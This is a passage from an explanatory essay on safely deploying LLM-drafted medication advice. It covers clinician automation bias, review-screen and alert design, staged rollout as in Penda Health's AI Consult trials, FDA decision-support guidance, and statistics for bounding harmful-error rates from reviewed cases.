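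*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises conflicting research on when to show clinicians other kinds of AI advice. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, physicians diagnosed more accurately when they received the advice after making their own judgement. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite among veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, who rarely changed their minds once they had made a diagnosis.

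These findings may be compatible. People who commit first are probably harder to mislead and also harder to correct, so the net effect depends on how often the AI is right and they are wrong. Sign-off exists to catch the model's errors, so the clinic wants a nurse to keep a sound judgement when the model disagrees. The evidence on LLM output is incomplete. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians committed to an answer first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong, but the study had no comparison group that saw the model's answer first.

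### Showing the facts that would change the answer

The review screen can show the few facts most likely to make a medication reply wrong, namely recent kidney function, allergies, pregnancy and the full medicine list, each with the date someone last confirmed it. This makes checking easier and gives a careful reader facts that may show an error in the draft.

A study of pharmacists checking pills offers indirect support. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures, sometimes with advice from image-recognition software (not an LLM). They rejected 81.2% of bottles that held the wrong drug when they had no advice, and 76.7% when the software wrongly recommended accepting the bottle. This drop is small compared with the one among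 Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists. One likely reason is that the pharmacists had both pictures in front of them and could check the advice in seconds. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ greatly and the bottles with and without advice were not the same.

Some pharmacists also saw how confident the software was, and they rejected 83.3% of the bottles it had wrongly approved. Each group had 15 pharmacists, and each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so this seemingly useful improvement amounts to 25 correct rejections out of 30, compared with 23 in the comparison group.

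Extra information takes time to read. Tsai and colleagues tracked pharmacists' eyes during the same kind of task and found that they spent longer examining the original pictures when the screen showed the software's uncertainty. Some of that extra time may be useful checking, but a screen with 30 lab results would make the one that matters hard to find. Zhang and colleagues' pilot used this kind of layout with LLM drafts but planted no errors, so nobody knows how much it helps reviewers catch them.

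### An automatic check before the clinician

Pharmacies and hospitals already use databases of known drug interactions. Before a draft reaches the reviewer, software can identify the drugs in it and check each one against the patient's medicines and allergies. Fatigue doesn't affect this check, and neither do errors in what the LLM learned. But the check can't detect that a draft is missing a question about chest pain, and its results are unreliable if the medicine list is incomplete or wrong.

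The main problem with automated warnings is false alarms, because a clinician who clicks past 20 trivial warnings can easily click past a serious one. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Those figures are two decades old and concern clinicians' own prescriptions. Many of the overrides were also sensible, because the software warned about trivial interactions or ones the prescriber had already considered.

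Clinicians have shown similar resistance to LLM-based alerts. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomised trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which an LLM had raised a red alert about what a clinician had recorded. The panel rated the LLM's output at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

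Clinicians accept an LLM's wrong drafts and also disregard its good warnings, possibly because approving a draft saves work while acting on a warning creates it. If so, a serious drug interaction should block the draft, so that the easiest option is also the safe one. The list of interactions that can block a draft has to be short. Wrong alarms also mislead people. When the software in Lester and colleagues' study wrongly objected to a correctly filled bottle, pharmacists' accuracy fell from 94.6% to as low as 81.2%. Kim and colleagues found that wrong objections to a decision a pharmacist had already made reduced trust in the software more than wrong advice shown from the start, though the difference was only about two points on a 100-point scale.

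Other language models can do the preliminary check instead of a database, and one trial gives this some support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) randomised 72 trained physicians, who diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three LLMs of different families. The physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

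The result is encouraging, but the trial again concerned diagnosis and tested both aids together. The traffic light may also do worse with real mistakes. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason to expect other models to make the same ones. When an LLM's mistake comes from something common to most models' training data, the other three could well give it a green light.

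### Planted errors and hourly limits

Planted errors measure the catch rate and may also keep reviewers attentive during long runs of good drafts. Airport security has long done something similar, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a clinic, the software would alert the nurse immediately if she missed a planted error.

If ten nurses each review 60 drafts a day and one draft in 50 has a planted error, the team sees 240 planted errors over 20 working days. If they catch half, the measured catch rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to notice a serious decline. The drawbacks are the time spent on fake drafts, some resentment, and a small risk that a software fault sends a fake draft to a patient.

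No one seems to have tested whether regularly planting errors in LLM drafts makes reviewers more attentive, and Choudhury and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it would. Their participants saw wrong recommendations more than half the time and got immediate feedback, but still accepted half of them.

Limiting how many drafts a reviewer checks per hour directly addresses volume and fatigue. US laboratory rules, for example, allow one person to screen at most 100 slides for cervical cancer in 24 hours. There is no comparable evidence for where to set the limit for LLM drafts, and halving the pace doubles the staff time. A clinic can get some of the benefit with less staff time by not drafting replies to messages that don't need one. The limit should also count minutes with the draft and record open, since a nurse could meet a limit of 15 drafts an hour by approving them all in the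 last five minutes.

### A pharmacist or a second reviewer

The clinic can send drafts to a pharmacist or require two approvals for drugs where mistakes are most dangerous, such as blood thinners, insulin and anti-seizure medicines. A pharmacist mainly fills gaps in expertise, while a second reviewer helps with lapses of attention, as long as the two reviewers' lapses don't coincide. If one reviewer catches 30% of harmful errors and another catches 60%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − (0.70 × 0.40), or 72%. They will catch fewer if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the draft, because that approval also acts as an anchor.

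This remedy takes scarce staff time and delays the reply, which matters when a patient needs to know whether to take tonight's dose. Pharmacists also miss errors. Without any AI advice, they accepted 18.8% of wrongly filled bottles. It is still unknown how much a pharmacist's check helps when an LLM wrote the advice, since Ong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues studied human prescribers' errors.

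### Ibuprofen for a patient on apixaban

Suppose a 72-year-old man messages his clinic to ask what he can take for a sore back. He takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to lower his risk of stroke from an irregular heartbeat, but he doesn't mention it. The model doesn't account for it either, and drafts a friendly reply recommending 400 mg of ibuprofen with food, up to three times a day, for a few days. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining and makes platelets less able to start a clot. Apixaban blocks a later step in clotting, so taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding.

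On a plain approve-or-edit screen, the nurse sees the man's message and the draft, but his medicine list is in another window. The dose is normal for an adult, "with food" sounds careful, and the previous 40 drafts were fine, so she has no reason to open the list, where she would find the problem. She adds a line telling him to get in touch if the pain lasts more than two weeks, then approves the reply after 25 seconds. The log records an edited draft, which looks as if she checked it properly.

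A redesigned screen runs the database check first. The check finds ibuprofen in the draft and apixaban on the medicine list, blocks the draft and sends the case to a pharmacist, because blood thinners are on the clinic's high-risk list. The pharmacist sees the man's message beside his medicines, allergies and latest kidney test, with the draft still hidden. She writes "avoid ibuprofen; acetaminophen if liver is fine; has he already taken any?" before opening the draft.

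Her note contradicts the recommendation and shows that the draft should have included a question about what he had already taken. She calls him, and he says he has been taking ibuprofen for three days. He has no black stools or other signs of bleeding, so she tells him to stop taking it, explains which signs need urgent care, and lets his physician know. This takes her about eight minutes. A clinic wouldn't have time to do that for every message, so the high-risk list has to be selective.

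The redesigned screen would still fail if a hospital had started the apixaban last week and the clinic's medication list didn't include it. The database would find no interaction, the draft would go to the nurse as a routine case, and the panel of facts beside it might make her more confident than the plain screen did. Showing that someone last confirmed the list five months ago would give her a reason to doubt it. A safer rule is to ask every patient who wants a painkiller whether they take a blood thinner, and to hold the advice until they answer.

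## Releasing the system to healthcare workers first

Even a well-designed review screen has to work in real clinics, with slow computers, incomplete records and staff who did not volunteer for a study. Organisations can test this in steps, starting with the uses where a mistake is least likely to reach a patient.

### The order of the steps

| Step | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
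| Silent mode | Errors on live records, missing data, technical faults | How anyone reacts to the output |
| A few trained clinicians | Confusing screens, false alarms, advice that doesn't suit the clinic | Whether less enthusiastic colleagues will use it the same way |
| Healthcare workers generally | Ignored warnings, misplaced trust, problems under full load | What happens when patients write the questions |
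| Patients, with sign-off | Facts that patients leave out, replies they misunderstand | What would happen without the clinician |
| Patients, with less review | Which errors reach patients once fewer clinicians read the answers first | Rare injuries, until a great many patients have used it |

In silent mode, clinicians don't see the system's output, so staff can compare it with decisions it didn't influence. Uganda's health ministry tested an AI system (apparently not an LLM) that interprets fever cases this way. iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* reports that the software ran unseen in four districts while village health workers made their own assessments. After four months the organisers reported very high agreement, but they published no percentage or number of cases, so outsiders can't judge the result. The pilot also found supply shortages,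 poor connectivity and faulty devices, which would have undermined even a perfect model.

Silent mode raises an ethical problem when the hidden output is right. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave half of its clinicians an error-checking tool called AI Consult and ran it silently for the other half. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a young adult in the silent group who came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and later died. The software had raised several red alerts recommending a closer look at the patient's heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. An organisation should decide beforehand whether somebody will read the most serious silent alerts in time to act. Acting on them weakens the comparison, but that seems a small drawback.

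A few trained clinicians can find problems that appear only when someone uses the output. Penda's early testers found that acknowledging one red alert made the software check the next part of the record before the clinician had finished typing it, which set off another red alert. They also found that the tool required a more detailed patient history than the clinics could realistically record. Other faults appeared only in wider use. When Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians, the number of simultaneous requests slowed it so much that advice often arrived too late to be useful.

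Patients are first involved at the fourth step, when a clinician still approves every answer. The fifth step removes some of that protection, so it needs evidence from far more cases than the earlier steps do. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot uses a three-phase version of this sequence.

### Who can stop it, and what forces a step back

The organisation should name a clinician, such as the chief pharmacist, who can switch the system off without permission from the developer or from whoever pays for it. A nurse who sees a dangerous answer should also be able to stop the system for her own patients immediately, because the chief pharmacist may not hear about it until the next day.

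The clinic should restrict the system's use without discussion after certain events, such as a harmful error that reaches a patient and could have caused lasting injury, or a clear fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The extent of the restriction depends on the cause. If allergy lists stop loading, the clinic can suspend patient answers until the connection works again. If reviewers are missing more errors, it can return to full sign-off or send high-risk drafts to a pharmacist.

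If the underlying model changes, the system should go through the panel test and then silent mode again, even if the new model is better overall. The new model will probably make different mistakes from the ones reviewers have learned to look for. The second pass can be quicker because the staff already know the software. Changes to the prompt or the drug reference also call for a new test, though a short one may be enough for a minor change.

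Penda designed AI Consult to make GPT-4o easy to replace with another model. That is sensible, but it also makes it easy to switch models without repeating the tests. A clinic that rents its model may have to switch when the supplier withdraws it, so the clinic should keep a set of unused test cases ready.

Someone also has to check that the barriers between steps work. In the later trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians in the comparison group, which led to 45 recorded violations. Once the system is released to patients, a similar mistake could send them drafts that no clinician had approved.

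### Why healthcare workers come first

A pharmacist who reads that methotrexate for arthritis is a daily tablet is likely to recognise the mistake, while a patient starting the drug may have no reason to doubt it. Healthcare workers also know things about the patient that are missing from the software's information or that it fails to take into account. One of Penda's clinicians complained that AI Consult advised against injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything. The clinician could ignore this advice, but a patient might have followed it and kept trying to swallow tablets.

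Healthcare workers can also describe a fault precisely enough for the developer to fix it. Penda's clinicians reported that the software flagged a treatment plan as incomplete when they gave a single immediate dose. They also asked for advice that reflected the medicines available locally and the current guidelines for pregnant women. They rated 19,493 of the tool's 155,450 responses, about one in eight. Around 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, when Penda was still adjusting the prompts, and 4% to 7% were negative in each later week. The tool may have improved, but clinicians may also have stopped reporting problems.

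The case for starting with healthcare workers depends on how often they recognise bad advice, and in Nairobi they missed more than half of it.

### How US law treats professionals and patients

In the United States, developers also have a legal reason to start with professionals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but the 21st Century Cures Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, sets out the four conditions that software must meet:

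- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records, test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The third condition rules out software for patients. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. "Professional" means someone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. This includes nurses and pharmacists but not clinic receptionists.

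| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Warns a clinician about an interaction between two drugs | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis for the warning |
| Gathers possible medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a clinician prepare discharge papers | Not a device, on the same condition |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
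| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient with diabetes | A device |

The discharge example most closely resembles a draft reply that a nurse edits and approves. By the same reasoning, a tool that drafts medication advice for a nurse could fall outside device regulation, but it would probably become a device if it sent the advice directly to patients. A developer that replaces sign-off with less review could therefore face new legal requirements, even if the model doesn't change.

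A product can be a device without the FDA examining it before release. The agency says its existing policies for patient software still apply, and it does not intend to enforce requirements such as premarket clearance for some software that it currently considers low-risk.

The antibiotic example reflects the main change in the 2026 guidance. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 version clearly excluded software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, a specific treatment directive still fails the third condition, but the FDA will not enforce the rule when only one choice is appropriate. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision does not fundamentally deregulate this software.

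The fourth condition could be difficult for an LLM to meet. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the software, and that the software show the relevant patient data and note what is missing. A tool that recommends a dose without identifying the guideline or kidney test behind it gives the clinician little to review. The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions fails this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the output and automation bias increases under pressure. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may find other ways to satisfy the law.

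Qualifying for the exclusion is little evidence that a product is safe. Software that qualifies can reach clinicians without any FDA review, so the hospital's own tests may be the only independent ones. The fourth condition requires only that clinicians be able to check the advice, but patients' safety depends on whether clinicians actually check it.

### AI Consult's first version

Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship, provide most of the care and prescribe on their own. AI Consult sends a clinical officer's notes to GPT-4o, which looks for errors and suggests changes. The officer decides what to do, and AI Consult sends nothing to patients.

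In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team found no unsafe advice. It gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge the remaining case.

In a larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, including 37 that raised a major safety concern. The most common problem was recommending an inappropriate drug, which occurred in 54 responses. Six responses recommended an incorrect or unsafe dose.

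If 7.8% of responses were harmful by the standard that Penda's team used, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. So the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the panel noticed errors that Penda's team missed. The panel's review was not fully independent either, since some of the researchers work for Penda. Even so, the difference between the results is a good reason not to rely only on an organisation's own small audit when deciding whether a system moves to the next step.

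Agweyu and colleagues also recorded what clinicians did with the harmful advice. The final notes suggested that they adopted it fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Counting partial adoption as a miss, these clinicians, who were treating real patients, had a catch rate of about 42%, slightly above the 25% to 35% in Biro and colleagues' simulation of draft replies. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to the patients.

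The tool also reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, but in another 548 visits the panel found a risk that it had not reduced. Agweyu and colleagues point out that clinicians took up harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. This pattern, which a panel test could not have revealed, seriously weakens the argument that workers should get the system first because they can filter its output.

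### A trial across 15 clinics

Penda rebuilt the tool to check every visit automatically. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to read, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

Korom and colleagues tested this version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. There were 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, a total of 39,579. The abstract gives the total as 39,849, which is probably an error.

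A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how much less often the physicians found errors in the group that had the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First month | From 1 March, with active coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
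| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |
| Visits with the tool that ended with an unresolved red alert | 35–40% at the start | Fell to about 20% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. "Treatment" includes referrals, advice and follow-up as well as medicines, but the raters also found fewer visits with inappropriate medicines.

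The result is fairly strong evidence that the tool improved what clinicians recorded, but weaker evidence that it improved care, because the raters saw only the notes and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones. A physician rater may mark a plan as wrong because the notes omit something the clinician did. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained treatment errors (kappa 0.22). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters.

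### What changed after the first month

At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as clinicians in the silent group, who could not see them. Penda reviewed the alerts and found that most were sound, so it concentrated on getting clinicians to act on them. It had already fixed the tool's slow responses. Then a respected colleague in each clinic coached the others, and managers showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Penda also asked clinicians to enter prescriptions before the patient went to collect the medicines, so that any warning would appear before the patient received the wrong ones.

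The number of unresolved alerts then fell sharply in the group with the tool but not in the silent group. Korom and colleagues conclude that the coaching made the tool more effective. It probably did, but the software had also improved and the clinicians had more time to get used to it. The intervals for treatment errors in the two periods overlap, and the difference is just short of statistical significance by a rough calculation from those intervals.

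Coaching clinicians to resolve more alerts helps when the alerts are right, but it could also teach them to follow wrong ones. An organisation that tracks unresolved alerts should therefore also track how often clinicians accept bad advice. Penda's measure could not detect this, because following a mistaken red alert would have improved a clinician's score.

### What happened to the patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% responded. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant.

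Patients' reports may also be a poor way to detect bad prescribing. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after a visit in which raters judged a medicine inappropriate (7.9%) than after one with only appropriate medicines (12.3%). Someone who wants antibiotics for a cold may be satisfied to get them.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in one case it failed to warn about a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In another, an infant with a low oxygen level died after red alerts had recommended oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when the alerts did not always appear, so the clinician may not have seen them.

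The later trial, independent of OpenAI's study but using an almost identical tool, directly tested whether the tool affected patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, it enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers, whom the researchers randomised to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

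WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures. This is easy to misread because the decrease appears only after the adjustment. Before it, treatment failed for slightly more patients in the group with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

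Reviewers again rated the treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, but the trial found no clear change in prescribing. Clinicians with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for clinicians without it. They prescribed malaria drugs despite a negative or missing test to 6 of 30 treated patients with the tool and 7 of 29 without it. These groups are too small to rule out a useful improvement or some harm. The researchers describe the tool as safe, but caution that the trial could not detect rare severe events and did not establish that the two groups were equally safe.

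Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to follow the advice. That makes the trial a better guide to ordinary use but may also explain part of its weaker result.

### Chatbots with experts behind them

AI Consult comments on a clinician's work, so it differs a good deal from a system that answers patients. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a closer example, a chatbot that Microsoft Research developed with an eye hospital in India to answer questions about cataract surgery. The chatbot searches approved information and replies immediately, and an expert verifies the answer afterwards.

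As with Alan's chatbot Mo, a patient can act on a wrong answer before the correction arrives. In a trial with 55 participants, users found the chatbot valuable and said they trusted it because experts verified the answers. They could easily extend that trust to the first reply, which nobody has verified yet. A developer could reduce the risk by sending only practical information immediately and holding back answers about starting, stopping or changing a medicine until an expert has read them.

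*ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for India's community health workers, who stand between it and the patient. When the chatbot lacks an answer, more senior staff supply one. This form of escalation has the usual weakness that a confident wrong answer doesn't trigger it. Community health workers also have much less medical training than pharmacists, so the argument that workers can recognise bad advice is weaker for them.

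The main findings on CataractBot are about usefulness and trust, and do not include an error rate for medication advice. Neither project tested what happens when patients use the chatbot without experts or health workers involved, so the results would not justify removing the experts or health workers.

### From healthcare workers to patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, provides the most direct evidence on what happens without a clinician. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home.

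When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in only about a third of cases, no better than the comparison group. Participants often left out important details, and sometimes they did not include the right condition in their answer even though the model had mentioned it. Much of the models' medical knowledge was lost in the conversation, so a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

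The study did not test medication advice, and its participants acted out somebody else's illness. People asking about their own tablets might give better information, or they might be too worried to read carefully. All three models are out of date. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts, but a developer would have to test that with members of the public, since the older models also did very well when tested on their own.

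A clinician who uses an LLM decides which facts to enter, judges the answer and then carries out the treatment. Patients on their own must do all of this, usually without knowing which facts matter. In Agweyu and colleagues' review, 7.8% of the responses contained potentially harmful advice, and some of that advice reached the final notes in 4.6% of visits. If patients had received the same responses and followed all of them, the 4.6% would have risen to 7.8%. It could have risen further if patients had described their problems less completely than the clinical officers did.

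It could also have been lower, because many patients' questions, such as whether to take a tablet with food, are simpler than those a clinical officer faces. Results from clinicians can't settle this or show whether patients would follow good advice. Even Penda's clinicians needed personal coaching before they acted on most of the serious warnings.

Brodeur and colleagues' Boston study let real patients use a chatbot under live supervision but did not show them the management plans. A small trial could test giving patients a chatbot's advice about their medicines. In this trial, 300 adults who take several long-term medicines would write their own questions to the chatbot. The software would hold each answer until a pharmacist approved it, and would send any message that mentions an urgent symptom straight to a nurse.

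After the model has drafted its answer, the pharmacist phones the patient, asks for any missing facts and writes a complete version of the question. The researchers give this version to the same model. An independent panel then scores both answers against the full facts, without knowing which version of the question produced each answer. The difference between the two error rates shows how much harm comes from the way patients ask. The panel's scores also show how many harmful drafts the pharmacist missed.

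After the approved answer arrives, a researcher phones the patient and asks them to explain, without looking at it, what they will do about the medicine. A second pharmacist compares this explanation with the approved advice and corrects any misunderstanding. If 10% of the patients misunderstood, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%. The trial would measure two things that no study of clinicians can, but it would be too small to detect rare injuries, and the phone call might make patients read more carefully than usual.

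The remedy would also depend on the results. If most harmful drafts came from missing facts, the developer could make the software ask about other medicines, pregnancy and kidney disease before it answers. If patients misread correct answers, more careful sign-off would not help much, because the pharmacist approves the text without seeing how the patient interprets it.

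## How many reviewed cases justify less review

Suppose clinicians have reviewed and approved 250 of a system's answers without finding a harmful error, and the clinic now wants to move their review to after patients receive the answers. Any harmful errors would then reach patients before a clinician could catch them, so the clinic needs to know how high the system's rate of harmful errors could be even though none appeared in 250 answers.

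### The rule of three

As before, let p be the share of answers that contain a harmful error, and assume for now that reviewers notice every one. The chance that a single answer is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.1%, 250 clean answers in a row would happen 78% of the time. If p were 5%, it would happen about 3 times in a million. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

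(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If clinicians review 250 answers and find no harmful errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harmful error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or about 1.2%. The true rate could still be one harmful error in every 84 answers.

A shortcut gives nearly the same result. Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works well for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). To bound the rate at 0.1%, the clinic needs 3/0.001, or about 3,000 clean reviews.

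The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a version for other confidence levels, and at 99% the 3 becomes 4.6.

Even a 0.1% error rate produces many harmful answers in a busy system. The expected number of harmful answers is the rate multiplied by the total number of answers, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses as a first approximation. A hospital that sends 50,000 answers a year would expect 50 harmful ones at 0.1% and 600 at 1.2%.

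### Correcting for errors that reviewers miss

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before reading anything into a count of zero. For sign-off, the catch rate s answers that question. Reviewers record a harmful error only if the answer contains one and they catch it, which has probability p × s. A clean run therefore bounds ps, not p:

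ps ≈ 3/n, so p ≈ 3/(ns).

If reviewers catch 30% of errors (s = 0.3), about the share physicians caught in Biro and colleagues' simulation, then 250 reviews that find no errors put the upper bound on the error rate at 3/(250 × 0.3), or 4%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3/(0.001 × 0.3), or 10,000 such reviews.

If reviewers do find an error, the clinic can still calculate a bound, but the 3 becomes a larger number.

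| Harmful errors found | Number that replaces the 3 | Reviews needed for a 0.1% bound if reviewers catch every error | Reviews needed if they catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4,700 | 15,800 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6,300 | 21,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 10,500 | 35,000 |

The catch rate, s, is itself an estimate. If a clinic plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 15, s is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Putting 19% into the formula raises the bound for 250 clean reviews from 4% to 6.3%. The higher bound is overcautious because it assumes bad luck both in the clean run and in the test of the reviewers. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures compounds the pessimism in this way. Planting more errors is better because it narrows the interval.

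### Errors concentrated in one drug

The formula also assumes that the reviewed cases are independent draws from the requests the system will get later. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that 2,000 related answers can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Medication errors are often related. A model that has learned the wrong kidney-function limit for one drug will probably repeat the mistake with many patients who take it, and reviewing correct answers about other drugs won't reveal it.

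Suppose the 250 reviews cover only 25 of the drugs on the system's list, with ten cases each, and the results for two patients on the same drug have a correlation of 0.5. Survey statisticians adjust for this correlation by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per drug and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 250 reviews provide about as much information as 45 independent ones. The bound rises from 1.2% to about 6.6% with perfect reviewers, and to 22% with reviewers who catch 30% of errors. The correction is rough when errors are rare, but it indicates how much reviewing the same drugs repeatedly weakens the evidence.

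Spreading the reviews over more drugs reduces repetition but leaves very little evidence about each one. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot starts with 250 patients and a list of about 190 drugs, an average of about 1.3 cases per drug. Even if patients were equally likely to request each drug, about 50 of the 190 would probably not come up. After one case without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on a drug's error rate is 95%, and after two it is 78%.

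A serious fault in one drug can easily go unnoticed in a sample like this. Suppose the system makes a harmful error in half of all renewals of the blood thinner apixaban and never makes one with any other drug. If one request in 190 is for apixaban, the overall error rate is only 0.26%. Perfect reviewers would have a 52% chance of finding no errors in 250 reviews, and reviewers who catch 30% of errors would have an 82% chance. The clinic could correctly report a low average error rate while half of its apixaban patients received a harmful decision.

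The mix of requests can also change after release, since a pilot's first volunteers may be younger and take fewer medicines than the patients who join later. Zhao describes an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed share of each kind in users' requests.

The practical answer is to group drugs on which the model is likely to make the same mistakes, such as those that the kidneys clear, and to calculate an upper bound on the error rate for each group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists can apply the rule of three to subgroups. Bounding one group's error rate at 1% takes 300 reviews that find no errors, or 1,000 if reviewers catch 30% of errors. At that catch rate, ten groups would need 10,000 reviews. A group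 of drugs that patients seldom ask about will have a high bound for a long time, simply because there is little evidence about it.

Testing many groups also gives an unsafe system more chances to pass. If the true error rate were 1% in all ten groups, each group would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. Requiring 99% confidence for each group reduces that 40% to about 10%. A developer who restarts the count after each failure also gives the system more chances to pass.

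### Why 91% agreement is not enough

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended and wanted more information about the other 9%.

To judge how often the system matches a clinician's decision, the clinic needs to know how often clinicians agree with each other. Two physicians could independently decide the same 500 renewals without seeing the system's decisions. If they agree on 92%, a system that matches them 91% of the time is about as consistent as a colleague. If they agree on 99%, the same system disagrees with a physician nine times as often as another physician would. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, is also useful here. Both physicians should gather their own information. If they rely on a medicine list that the system compiled, and the list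 omits a drug, they may both make the same wrong decision as the system.

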